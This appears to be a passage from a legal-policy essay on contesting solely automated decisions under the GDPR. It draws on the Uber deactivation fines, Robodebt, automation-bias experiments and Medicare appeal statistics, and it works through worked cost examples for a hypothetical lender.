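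A deployer should not ask its reviewers to defer to a solely automated decision the way courts often defer to an official's. Courts often uphold an official's decision unless it is clearly unreasonable, partly because the official has already considered the case. No person has considered a case that was decided solely by automated means. The deployer can still fairly insist that reviewers apply its ordinary criteria, since people who contest a decision shouldn't get easier terms than people who don't.

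A fresh decision could also be worse for the person. If a lender offered €5,000 instead of €8,000 and the reviewer could then refuse the loan, few applicants would risk contesting the offer. The GDPR doesn't address this. A deployer that wants people to use the right should promise not to worsen the result, except perhaps if the review uncovers fraud.

A person can get a fresh decision and still fail because the reviewer presumes that the machine was right. Suppose a platform's software flags a driver for taking a detour to inflate a fare, and he says the police had closed the road. A careful reviewer considers the whole case but upholds the accusation unless the driver can prove the closure, and by then nobody has a record of it. In Britain, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many based on figures from faulty accounting software called Horizon. Under English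 law, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defendant produced evidence that it wasn't. The presumption was not the only cause of the scandal. The Post Office also withheld evidence of faults, which the presumption made harder for defendants to demand.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) places the burden of proof on the organisation that operates the system. This makes sense for the facts and methods the organisation relied on, because it holds the records, but less sense for facts that only the applicant can show, such as her parents' willingness to guarantee the rent. The applicant should have to raise a specific ground and provide what evidence she reasonably can, and the organisation should then have to justify the entry or rule she disputes.

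The reviewer may still treat the system's result as evidence. Suppose only 5% of applicants who dispute a debt are right. Of those, 90% can get a letter from the creditor confirming it, while 1% of the others produce a false one. Out of 10,000 disputes, reviewers would receive 450 genuine letters and 95 false ones, so an applicant with a letter is 83% likely to be right. Even a reviewer who began with strong confidence in the system should then side with that applicant, and demanding certainty would mean rejecting hundreds of people with genuine letters.

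A person who contests a decision also needs reasons for the response to her challenge, not only for the original decision. Suppose a caseworker reconsiders a claimant's benefit from scratch, keeps paying her during the review and then sends one line rejecting her challenge. The caseworker may have read her tenancy agreement and found that it had expired, or may have missed it in the attachments. The claimant can't tell which, so she doesn't know whether to send a new agreement, go to court or give up.

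### While the challenge is pending

A council's software allocates school places by distance and measures one family's distance from the wrong entrance to their building. The parents contest the decision to refuse their child a place. A panel reconsiders the case from the beginning, gives full reasons, corrects the distance for their neighbours and offers compensation, but not until November. By then the school is full and the child has spent two months elsewhere.

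One remedy is suspensive effect, under which a contested decision doesn't apply until the deployer or a court settles the challenge. German administrative law works this way by default for decisions that burden someone, with exceptions such as tax demands. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such rule, but under Article 18 a person who disputes the accuracy of her data can require the deployer to stop using them, with some exceptions, while it checks them. A credit agency would then have to leave a disputed debt out of new scores, but this doesn't undo a refusal a lender has already sent.

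Suspensive effect works best when a decision takes away something the person already has, such as a benefit or an account. Suspending a refusal doesn't give an applicant the loan or school place she applied for, so she needs another kind of interim relief, such as a provisional school place or a promise to hold a flat for her.

Pausing every contested decision would invite people to contest just to gain time. American judges face a similar problem when they decide whether to grant an injunction before a trial. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula, which for contested decisions becomes:

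**chance the challenge succeeds × harm of waiting > chance it fails × harm of pausing the decision**

Suppose a benefits office stops a claimant's €900 monthly payment, challenges take a month, and 20% of them succeed. If the office keeps paying during challenges and later recovers two thirds of what it overpaid, each failed challenge costs it €300, which averages €240 across all challenges. If it stops paying, a claimant who wins gets the €900 back but may be harmed by going without it for a month. If one in ten wrongly stopped claimants loses her home, and that harm is valued at €20,000, the average harm is €2,000 per wrongly stopped claimant, or €400 across all challenges. The office should keep paying because €400 is more than €240. The answer changes if a passenger has accused a driver of assault, because letting him drive during the challenge could do far more harm than the loss of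 his income.

The table compares what people can recover if they win later.

| Decision | What a later win restores | What it may leave behind | What would help in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a car loan | The loan | A delay, or a dearer loan already signed | A fast answer at the original interest rate |
| Closure of a driver's account | Access to work | Lost income and the debts that followed | Reopening the account, unless this is dangerous |
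| End of a benefit | The missing payments | Rent arrears or eviction | Continued payment |
| Refusal of a school place | A place, if one is left | Months at another school | A provisional place |

A delayed loan is the easiest harm to reverse, provided the applicant can wait. A driver's lost income is harder to reverse because reopening the account restores only future earnings. The driver may recover fully if past earnings are repaid quickly, but repayment after an eviction won't restore the home. Money is the wrong kind of remedy for a child who has missed a term of school.

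Even a quick reversal can come too late. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that set nearly 40% of A-level grades below the teachers' assessments. The government abandoned it four days after publishing the results, but some students had already lost their university places for that autumn. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) raises a similar doubt about online platforms, where a human may review an automated removal only after a complaint. If a platform removes a post about a Saturday demonstration and restores it on Monday, the post can no longer help people attend.

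### Paying for the harm

Suppose an online marketplace closes a toy seller's account by mistake on the last weekend before Christmas. A human reconsiders the case within a day, gives reasons and reopens the account. Few reviews could be faster, but the seller has lost her best sales day of the year, and her successful challenge is worth little to her unless the marketplace compensates her for that loss.

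Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and other damage, but only if someone infringed the regulation. The CJEU held in 2023 that an infringement without damage is not enough. A system may make a poor prediction even when its deployer has a valid exemption, accurate data and proper safeguards. The person affected could then win her challenge but have no claim under Article 82, because she cannot show an infringement. Contract law might help her, depending on the terms. A legislature could require deployers to pay for losses from any decision they reverse, at least when the decision took away someone's livelihood.

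Deployers should owe compensation for mistakes that a prior check would have caught, even though they would object that they don't usually owe it when a human employee makes an honest mistake. They saved the cost of checking, and someone has to bear the cost of the mistakes. Compensation also gives them a reason to answer challenges quickly.

### The same mistake in other files

In 2015, the Australian government began using a scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayments from welfare recipients. The scheme averaged each person's yearly income across fortnights and treated any mismatch with the income they had reported as a debt. From 2017, members of a review tribunal set aside individual debts because the averages didn't prove that the person owed anything. Those people got a fresh decision with reasons and no longer had to pay. But the government neither appealed nor changed its method,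 and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients didn't learn of them. The scheme continued until November 2019 and affected hundreds of thousands of people.

The invented lender could repeat this pattern even in good faith. It wrongly refuses 600 freelancers a year because its model underrates them. If 2% of them contest and all win, the lender corrects 12 refusals and leaves 588 in place. Once it knows the cause, it could reopen the files of the other 1,988 freelancers it refused. At 20 minutes per file and €40 an hour, this would cost about €26,500, or €45 per mistake if the clerks found all 588. That is much cheaper than a general search, because the lender knows from the successful challenges which files to check.

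Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't clearly require a company to correct the model behind a contested decision. The GDPR's accuracy principle would oblige a credit agency to correct a wrong entry in all its records, but a model that underrates freelancers may contain no false entry about any of them. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving groups a right to contest AI systems. A freelancers' association could then challenge the model itself, using evidence from many refusals that no single applicant would have. Applicants would still need to bring individual challenges against mistakes that affect only one person.

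### Uber's automated suspensions

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and its automated decisions to disconnect them. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The complaint led to three fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 for the automated decisions. The authority dated the third decision 17 August and announced it four days later.

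The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022. According to CNA, Uber's software acted on low ratings and also suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as making unnecessary detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) notes that the authority applied the prohibition to both temporary and permanent deactivations.

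The CNIL says these decisions involved no human intervention at all. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* instead reports that Uber could carry out a human review, but that the review was not effective or capable of changing the outcome. Both accounts can be true if the review came later or was mainly a formality. On either account, nobody with the power to change the decision considered the driver's case before he lost access to the app.

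The authority also found that Uber had given drivers too little information. A spokesman, Mark Schenkel, said this had prevented drivers from properly understanding and challenging the decisions (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*).

Uber disputes both the findings and the amount of the fine. It says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated a permanent closure, and that it abandoned the practices years ago, according to Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda*. The last point may justify a lower fine, but it doesn't show that the practices were lawful at the time. Whether Uber automated permanent closures for low ratings is a question of fact, and if it could show that a person really decided those cases, a large part of the authority's finding would no longer stand.

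PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover. The GDPR allows up to 4%. Uber's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to the EDPB. Uber is also contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024.

None of the money goes to the drivers. A driver who lost a month's income in 2018 would still have to bring his own claim or join someone else's. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Even if a claim succeeds, some drivers would be compensated about a decade after their suspension.

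### The Amsterdam appeal rulings

Other drivers had themselves sued Uber and a rival platform, Ola, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on their cases in April 2023. One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because specialists at its Kraków office had reviewed them, and a lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

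The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give the reviewers their side. The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. In the related cases, it ordered the platforms to disclose more about automated systems that affected drivers' work and pay, including fraud scores at Ola, and rejected the platforms' attempts to withhold this information as trade secrets.

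These rulings matter for the right to contest because the court made Uber prove that its reviewers had really decided. Otherwise, the drivers would have needed evidence from inside the company to prove that they had not. But an explanation only gives drivers a basis for a challenge, and even that was hard to get. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied with the order in two drivers' cases and put the accumulated penalties at €584,000.

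### Whether a brief suspension can be lawful and fair

Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at Uber's decisions first. The law firm Mills & Reeve concludes more mildly, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), that a human must remain available to step in when people find a result unfair. Under Article 22, later review is enough only if an exemption applies. Mills & Reeve notes that Uber's process would not automatically have been legal under Britain's more permissive law either, because legality there depends on safeguards.

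A very short suspension might not have a significant effect, in which case Article 22 wouldn't apply. A driver who earns €20 an hour loses about €7 if the app locks him out for 20 minutes while he confirms his identity, but €800 if it locks him out for a 40-hour week. Uber argued that suspensions were *usually* brief, but that doesn't settle whether they were significant, because a driver doesn't know at the start how long his will last. Sarra argues that deployers should judge significance in advance, by a general standard, so that they know which decisions need a human. On that view, a suspension with a fixed limit of 20 minutes could be insignificant, but an open-ended one couldn't become insignificant just because it ended early.

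For longer suspensions, the platform would have to show that automation was necessary for its contract with the driver. It could plausibly show this when an account has been stolen, but not when a driver's ratings have been low for weeks.

A lawful suspension can still be unfair if the driver has to ask for a review and wait. The platform should start the review itself, tell him at once what he is suspected of, and reopen the account by default if nobody has confirmed the suspension within a few hours. It should also pay him for the lost time if the suspicion was unfounded, because otherwise it has little reason to review quickly. Suppose it suspends 1,000 drivers a year, 200 of whom did nothing wrong, and compensation is €20 an hour. It owes those 200 drivers €12,000 in total if reviews take three working hours, but €160,000 if they take a working week, money it could spend on reviewers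 instead.

The default reopening could let a real fraudster back in when the reviewers are busy. The platform could limit this risk by holding back disputed fares while letting the driver work. It could not accept the same risk after an accusation of violence, so those suspensions should last until a person has decided.

The Platform Work Directive rules out even this arrangement for drivers and couriers in EU countries that have put the directive into national law. A bank that freezes an account or a marketplace that blocks a seller could still use the arrangement.

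## Evidence on how well review after the decision protects people

The right to contest a decision helps only the people who use it, and many people wrongly refused by an automated system never do. Prior human review covers everyone, but the reviewer may approve the system's mistakes. One way to compare the two safeguards is to count how many of the same 100 wrong decisions each would correct.

For prior review, that number is the catch rate. The 60% catch rate used so far for the invented lender's clerks was an assumption. Researchers have measured how people respond to a machine's wrong advice, and their results vary widely.

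### How often people accept a wrong answer

Some of the worst results come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system and were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

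These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, so part of the fall may come from losing good advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) makes that comparison for a different group of clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time when they worked alone and 50% when they saw its output. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points, far less than the radiologists' figures suggest.

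Pathologists and other medical experts deferred to the AI even less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper therefore reports automation bias in about 7% of assessments. But the experts must have accepted wrong advice more than 7% of the times they received it, because the 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right.

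People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants accepted incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem the system fails to flag, such as a stranger's debt on someone's credit report.

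### Why the results differ

Findings on automation bias vary partly because researchers choose different people and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, researchers found weaker automation bias or none.

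This gives some reason to expect more from a loan officer than from an anonymous online worker. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and nearly a third of the suggestions they saw in the experiment were wrong. Only 5% of the lender's refusals are wrong, so a loan officer reviewing them has less reason to stay alert than the radiologists had.

A better AI system can make human review less effective. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI system but performed worse than inexperienced colleagues when given a higher-quality one. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The *International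 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The rate at which reviewers catch errors in one office is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

A high reversal rate doesn't show that a clerk overturns the right refusals, because reviewers who often disagree with a system aren't necessarily good at finding its mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a trial in which judges departed from the tool's recommendation 30% of the time. In one study it covers, only some judges did better than the algorithm. In another, on sentencing, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when judges would deviate, and black defendants received longer sentences.

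### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The experiment closest to the lender's situation involved 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked each professional to make twelve choices, each between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier played a lending game or done timed sums, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had repaid more or solved more sums.

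A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, despite the warning. Even when a system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. The advice still influenced them. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair system favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. In its summary of the experiment, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded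 that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Prior review can therefore fail even when the reviewer is willing to override the system. The professionals did so partly to suit their own preferences, and the system's bias still shaped their choices. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

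The experiment measured discrimination between applicants who differed in six listed characteristics, and the professionals had no files to check for mistakes. A clerk who sees that a debt belongs to someone else has a concrete reason to reverse the refusal. The results are therefore mainly a reason to doubt that clerks will notice a pattern, such as the model's low estimates for freelancers.

### The kinds of mistake people catch

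In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that supposedly came from an AI system against tables from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

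A loan clerk might show the same pattern. Checking a salary against a payslip is like finding a wrong digit, but noticing that the model has treated parental leave as unemployment requires understanding the rules. Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,500 wrong refusals contain a simple factual error and 600 depend on a misapplied rule. If clerks catch 80% of the factual errors and 30% of the others, they correct 720 and 180, which gives the 60% catch rate assumed earlier. If only 300 of the mistakes are factual, the clerks correct 600 in total and the rate falls to 40%.

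These percentages would be too high for errors that nothing in the file contradicts, because the online workers could see the correct figure or the relevant rule.

Small features of the work also affected how many errors people caught. When workers had to type in the correct figure after marking one as wrong, they marked fewer as wrong. A lender shouldn't make its clerks fill in a long form to reverse a refusal if they can confirm one with a click. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a chance of a bonus for accuracy. This made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was under £1 and only the top tenth could win it. Workers who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors than those who liked it.

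Explanations do not reliably help a reviewer. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which people became more willing to accept a model's output when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct.

The EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the company that supplies the system, although the causes also lie with the organisation that uses it, which sets the workload and incentives. A clerk who is fully aware of the bias may still have only two minutes for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

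### When a required human protects the system

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that oversight rules generally leave the basic flaws of controversial government algorithms in place, while giving the algorithms legitimacy and shielding agencies and vendors from accountability.

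Suppose a government wants to use a tool that flags benefit claimants for fraud, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The government agrees that an official must approve each flag, which satisfies enough critics for the tool to go ahead. The official can't find the mistakes in the time available, so claimants are no safer. When a wrongly accused claimant complains, the agency can blame the official. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

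Crootof, Kaminski and Price see more value in requiring a person's approval. They discuss sign-off rules that make people gatekeepers at the end of a process and can improve safety even if the person can only stop the result. A clerk who can only block a refusal can still stop a plainly absurd one, though one who can correct the stranger's debt and run the model again would help the applicant more.

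Green's argument is strongest against an untested requirement for human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that he wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so. They think an effective overseer needs authority, knowledge, control over her own actions and attention, and the intention to reduce the risk. They consider the research on oversight mixed, and cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors.

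The argument applies equally to review after the decision, because a right that few people use can also legitimise a bad system. A lender criticised for refusing applications can point to the link for requesting human review, even if few applicants use it.

### How many people challenge a decision and how many win

Some of the most detailed figures on challenges come from American health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers require approval in advance for many treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials,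 up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

These decisions resemble solely automated ones, but clinical staff are supposed to check whether the treatment is necessary. Insurers use AI to help review some requests, and the figures don't separate those requests from the rest. A doctor who ordered the treatment can also appeal for the patient, which is help that most borrowers don't have, so the share of refused borrowers who ask for a review could well be lower than 11.5%.

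The share of denials that insurers overturn on appeal varies greatly between types of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2026) covers how 19 US insurers handled requests in June 2024 for places in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed against 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. The American Hospital Association reports that insurers overturned only 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

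The last column of the table is the share of denials that people appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded. The figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, also come from KFF.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Overturned per 1,000 denials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 171 |
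| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 52 |
| Traditional Medicare, some outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 15 |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 10 |

Appeals over medical equipment succeeded more than twice as often as those over ambulance transport. But so few people appealed equipment denials that, per 1,000 denials, appeals reversed about five times as many for ambulance transport as for equipment. A deployer that advertises a high success rate on appeal may therefore be correcting few of its decisions.

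KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers only the largest insurers. In 2025 they overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. The figures don't include the share of denials that were appealed. The 67% can't be compared directly with the 80.7% for 2024, because KFF calculated the two differently.

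The gap between the three markets may have a legal cause. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. If so, a lender might also review refusals more carefully if an outside body automatically checked the ones it upheld.

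### What a high success rate hides

The share of appealed denials that insurers overturn doesn't show how many of all denials are wrong, because most denials are never appealed. Out of 1,000 denials in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 115, and insurers overturned 93 of those, or about four in five. Nobody challenged the other 885. The number of wrong denials could have been 93 or fewer if all the unchallenged ones were correct, or as high as 978 if they were all mistaken.

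People are more likely to appeal when they have good evidence, a doctor willing to help or a great need for the treatment, so those who appeal are not a random sample. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake at first, since the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent later.

Only a check of randomly chosen denials can reveal the error rate. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 from the 12,273 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors examined the files and estimated that 13% of the denials, about 1,600 that week, were for treatment that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials that year,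 so treating the appeal success rate as the error rate would have overestimated the mistakes about sixfold.

The audit found that insurers had reversed some of the wrongful denials within three months, mostly after an appeal. These reversals made up 3% of all denials in the sample, or roughly a quarter of the 13% that were wrongful, though in such a small sample that is only a handful of cases. Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed, so the remaining mistakes persisted because nobody had challenged them, or at least because no challenge had succeeded within three months.

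Even when people appealed, the correction could come late. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan to show how far the disease had spread, although the original request contained enough evidence to approve it.

The audit also counts against prior review. Insurers' clinical staff are meant to review these requests, but 13% of the denials were still wrong. Some insurers applied stricter criteria than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and others asked for documents that were already on file. Staff could follow the insurer's instructions and still deny treatment the patient was entitled to. The audit doesn't show how many wrong denials the staff prevented, so it can't be used to calculate the share they caught.

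### Who does not ask

Insurers report Medicare appeals as totals for each contract, without patients' characteristics, so the figures give little information about which patients fail to appeal. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs many of its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Patients' willingness to complain is unlikely to differ twelvefold between two insurers, so the kind of treatment denied and the ease of appealing probably explain much of the gap.

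The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% for other patients. Frail residents may find it especially hard to appeal, but the figures don't include a separate appeal rate for them.

The Dutch survey and the study of social media users suggested that some people don't ask for a review because they have never heard of the right, and others because they expect no reply. Clearer notices can make people aware of the right, but they won't convince them that someone will read the appeal.

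The people a model treats worst can end up with the least protection if they seldom use their right to a review. Suppose 150 of the lender's 1,500 wrongly refused applicants ask for one. Freelancers make up 600 of the 1,500 but only 24 of the 150, because they assume that lenders dislike irregular incomes. If clerks correct 60% of the mistakes they review, about 14 freelancers and 76 others get their loans. Prior review with the same catch rate would help 360 freelancers and 540 others.

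A right to contest may make people feel better treated. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge a hypothetical loan-approval process. People considered the procedure fairer when applicants could contest the result, while human oversight had no detectable effect on their judgement. The experiment measured opinions and did not test whether contesting made decisions more accurate. People have a legitimate interest in a procedure they find fair, but a lender could improve its reputation by offering a right to contest while correcting hardly any mistakes.

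### The lender's 90 corrections and 900 corrections

Suppose the lender in the example drops prior review, tells every refused applicant about the right to human intervention and makes asking easy. Wrongly refused applicants are more likely to ask, because some can see that a debt isn't theirs. If 10% of the 1,500 wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the 28,500 rightly refused ones ask, the lender receives 150 requests from the first group and 1,425 from the second, or 1,575 in all.

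With the same clerks and the same 60% catch rate, the lender corrects 90 mistakes. At €6.67 each, the reviews cost €10,500, or about €117 per correction. Prior review of all 30,000 refusals corrects 900 mistakes for €200,000, or about €222 per correction.

Review on request costs €117 per correction, compared with €222 for prior review, because applicants help find the mistakes. Almost 10% of the files they send back contain a mistake, compared with 5% of all refusals. A lender that compares only the cost per correction will therefore choose review on request, but it helps a tenth as many people and leaves 1,410 wrongly refused, compared with 600 under prior review. The additional 810 corrections under prior review cost about €234 each, well below the €800 that a wrong refusal costs someone who needs a car loan.

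The result changes if clerks also grant loans they shouldn't. If they wrongly reverse 1% of the correct refusals they see, as in the earlier cost calculation, each useful correction costs about €856 under prior review and €433 under review on request. If a wrongful refusal causes €800 of harm, only review on request is worth its cost, unless the lender limits clerks to correcting facts.

The number of corrections under review on request follows from a short formula:

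**share of mistakes corrected = share notified × share who ask × share corrected**

The share of mistakes corrected by review after the decision is the product of three shares. The first, the share notified, is the proportion of wrongly refused people who learn that they can ask for a human. The second is the share of those people who ask, and the third is the share of their cases that the reviewer corrects. For the lender, 100% × 10% × 60% gives 6%, or 90 of 1,500 wrongly refused people. Under prior review, the share of mistakes corrected is the catch rate.

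| Change to review on request | Notified | Ask | Corrected | Mistakes corrected, out of 1,500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The lender's starting point | 100% | 10% | 60% | 90 |
| Only three in five know of the right | 60% | 10% | 60% | 54 |
| Reviewers never miss a mistake | 100% | 10% | 100% | 150 |
| Three times as many people ask | 100% | 30% | 60% | 270 |
| Everyone asks | 100% | 100% | 60% | 900 |

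Doubling any of the three shares doubles the result, so the lowest one usually offers the most room for improvement. For the lender, that is the share of people who ask for review. Getting everyone to ask would add 810 corrections, while perfect reviewers would add only 60. The Medicare audit also suggests that more appeals would help more than better reviewers, since insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed. But if a deployer tells nobody about the right, the result is zero, however careful its reviewers are.

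The formula doesn't account for when corrections arrive. If a third of the lender's 90 corrections come after the applicant has signed a more expensive loan elsewhere, only 60 prevent the harm. The share that comes too late could be much larger for a school place or a flat.

In this example, prior review corrects more mistakes than review on request if clerks catch more than 6% of them. Most of the experiments suggest that attentive people do, but a clerk who approves batches of refusals without opening the files may not. If such a clerk catches 3% of the mistakes, prior review corrects 45, half as many as a proper review of the 1,575 requests. Applicants' comments can also give review on request a higher catch rate than prior review. If they raise the rate to 90%, the lender corrects 135 mistakes, and prior review is better only if clerks catch more than 9%.

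A lender could also ask applicants for comments before a refusal takes effect. Suppose it sends each of the 30,000 a message two days beforehand, with the main reason and a button for reporting a mistake. If 40% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the rightly refused press the button, clerks review 3,450 files for €23,000. At the 60% catch rate, they correct 360 mistakes at about €64 each, before those applicants lose their loans. The 40% is a guess, but a lender could measure it within a few months by sending the message to some applicants and checking a random sample of the undisputed refusals.
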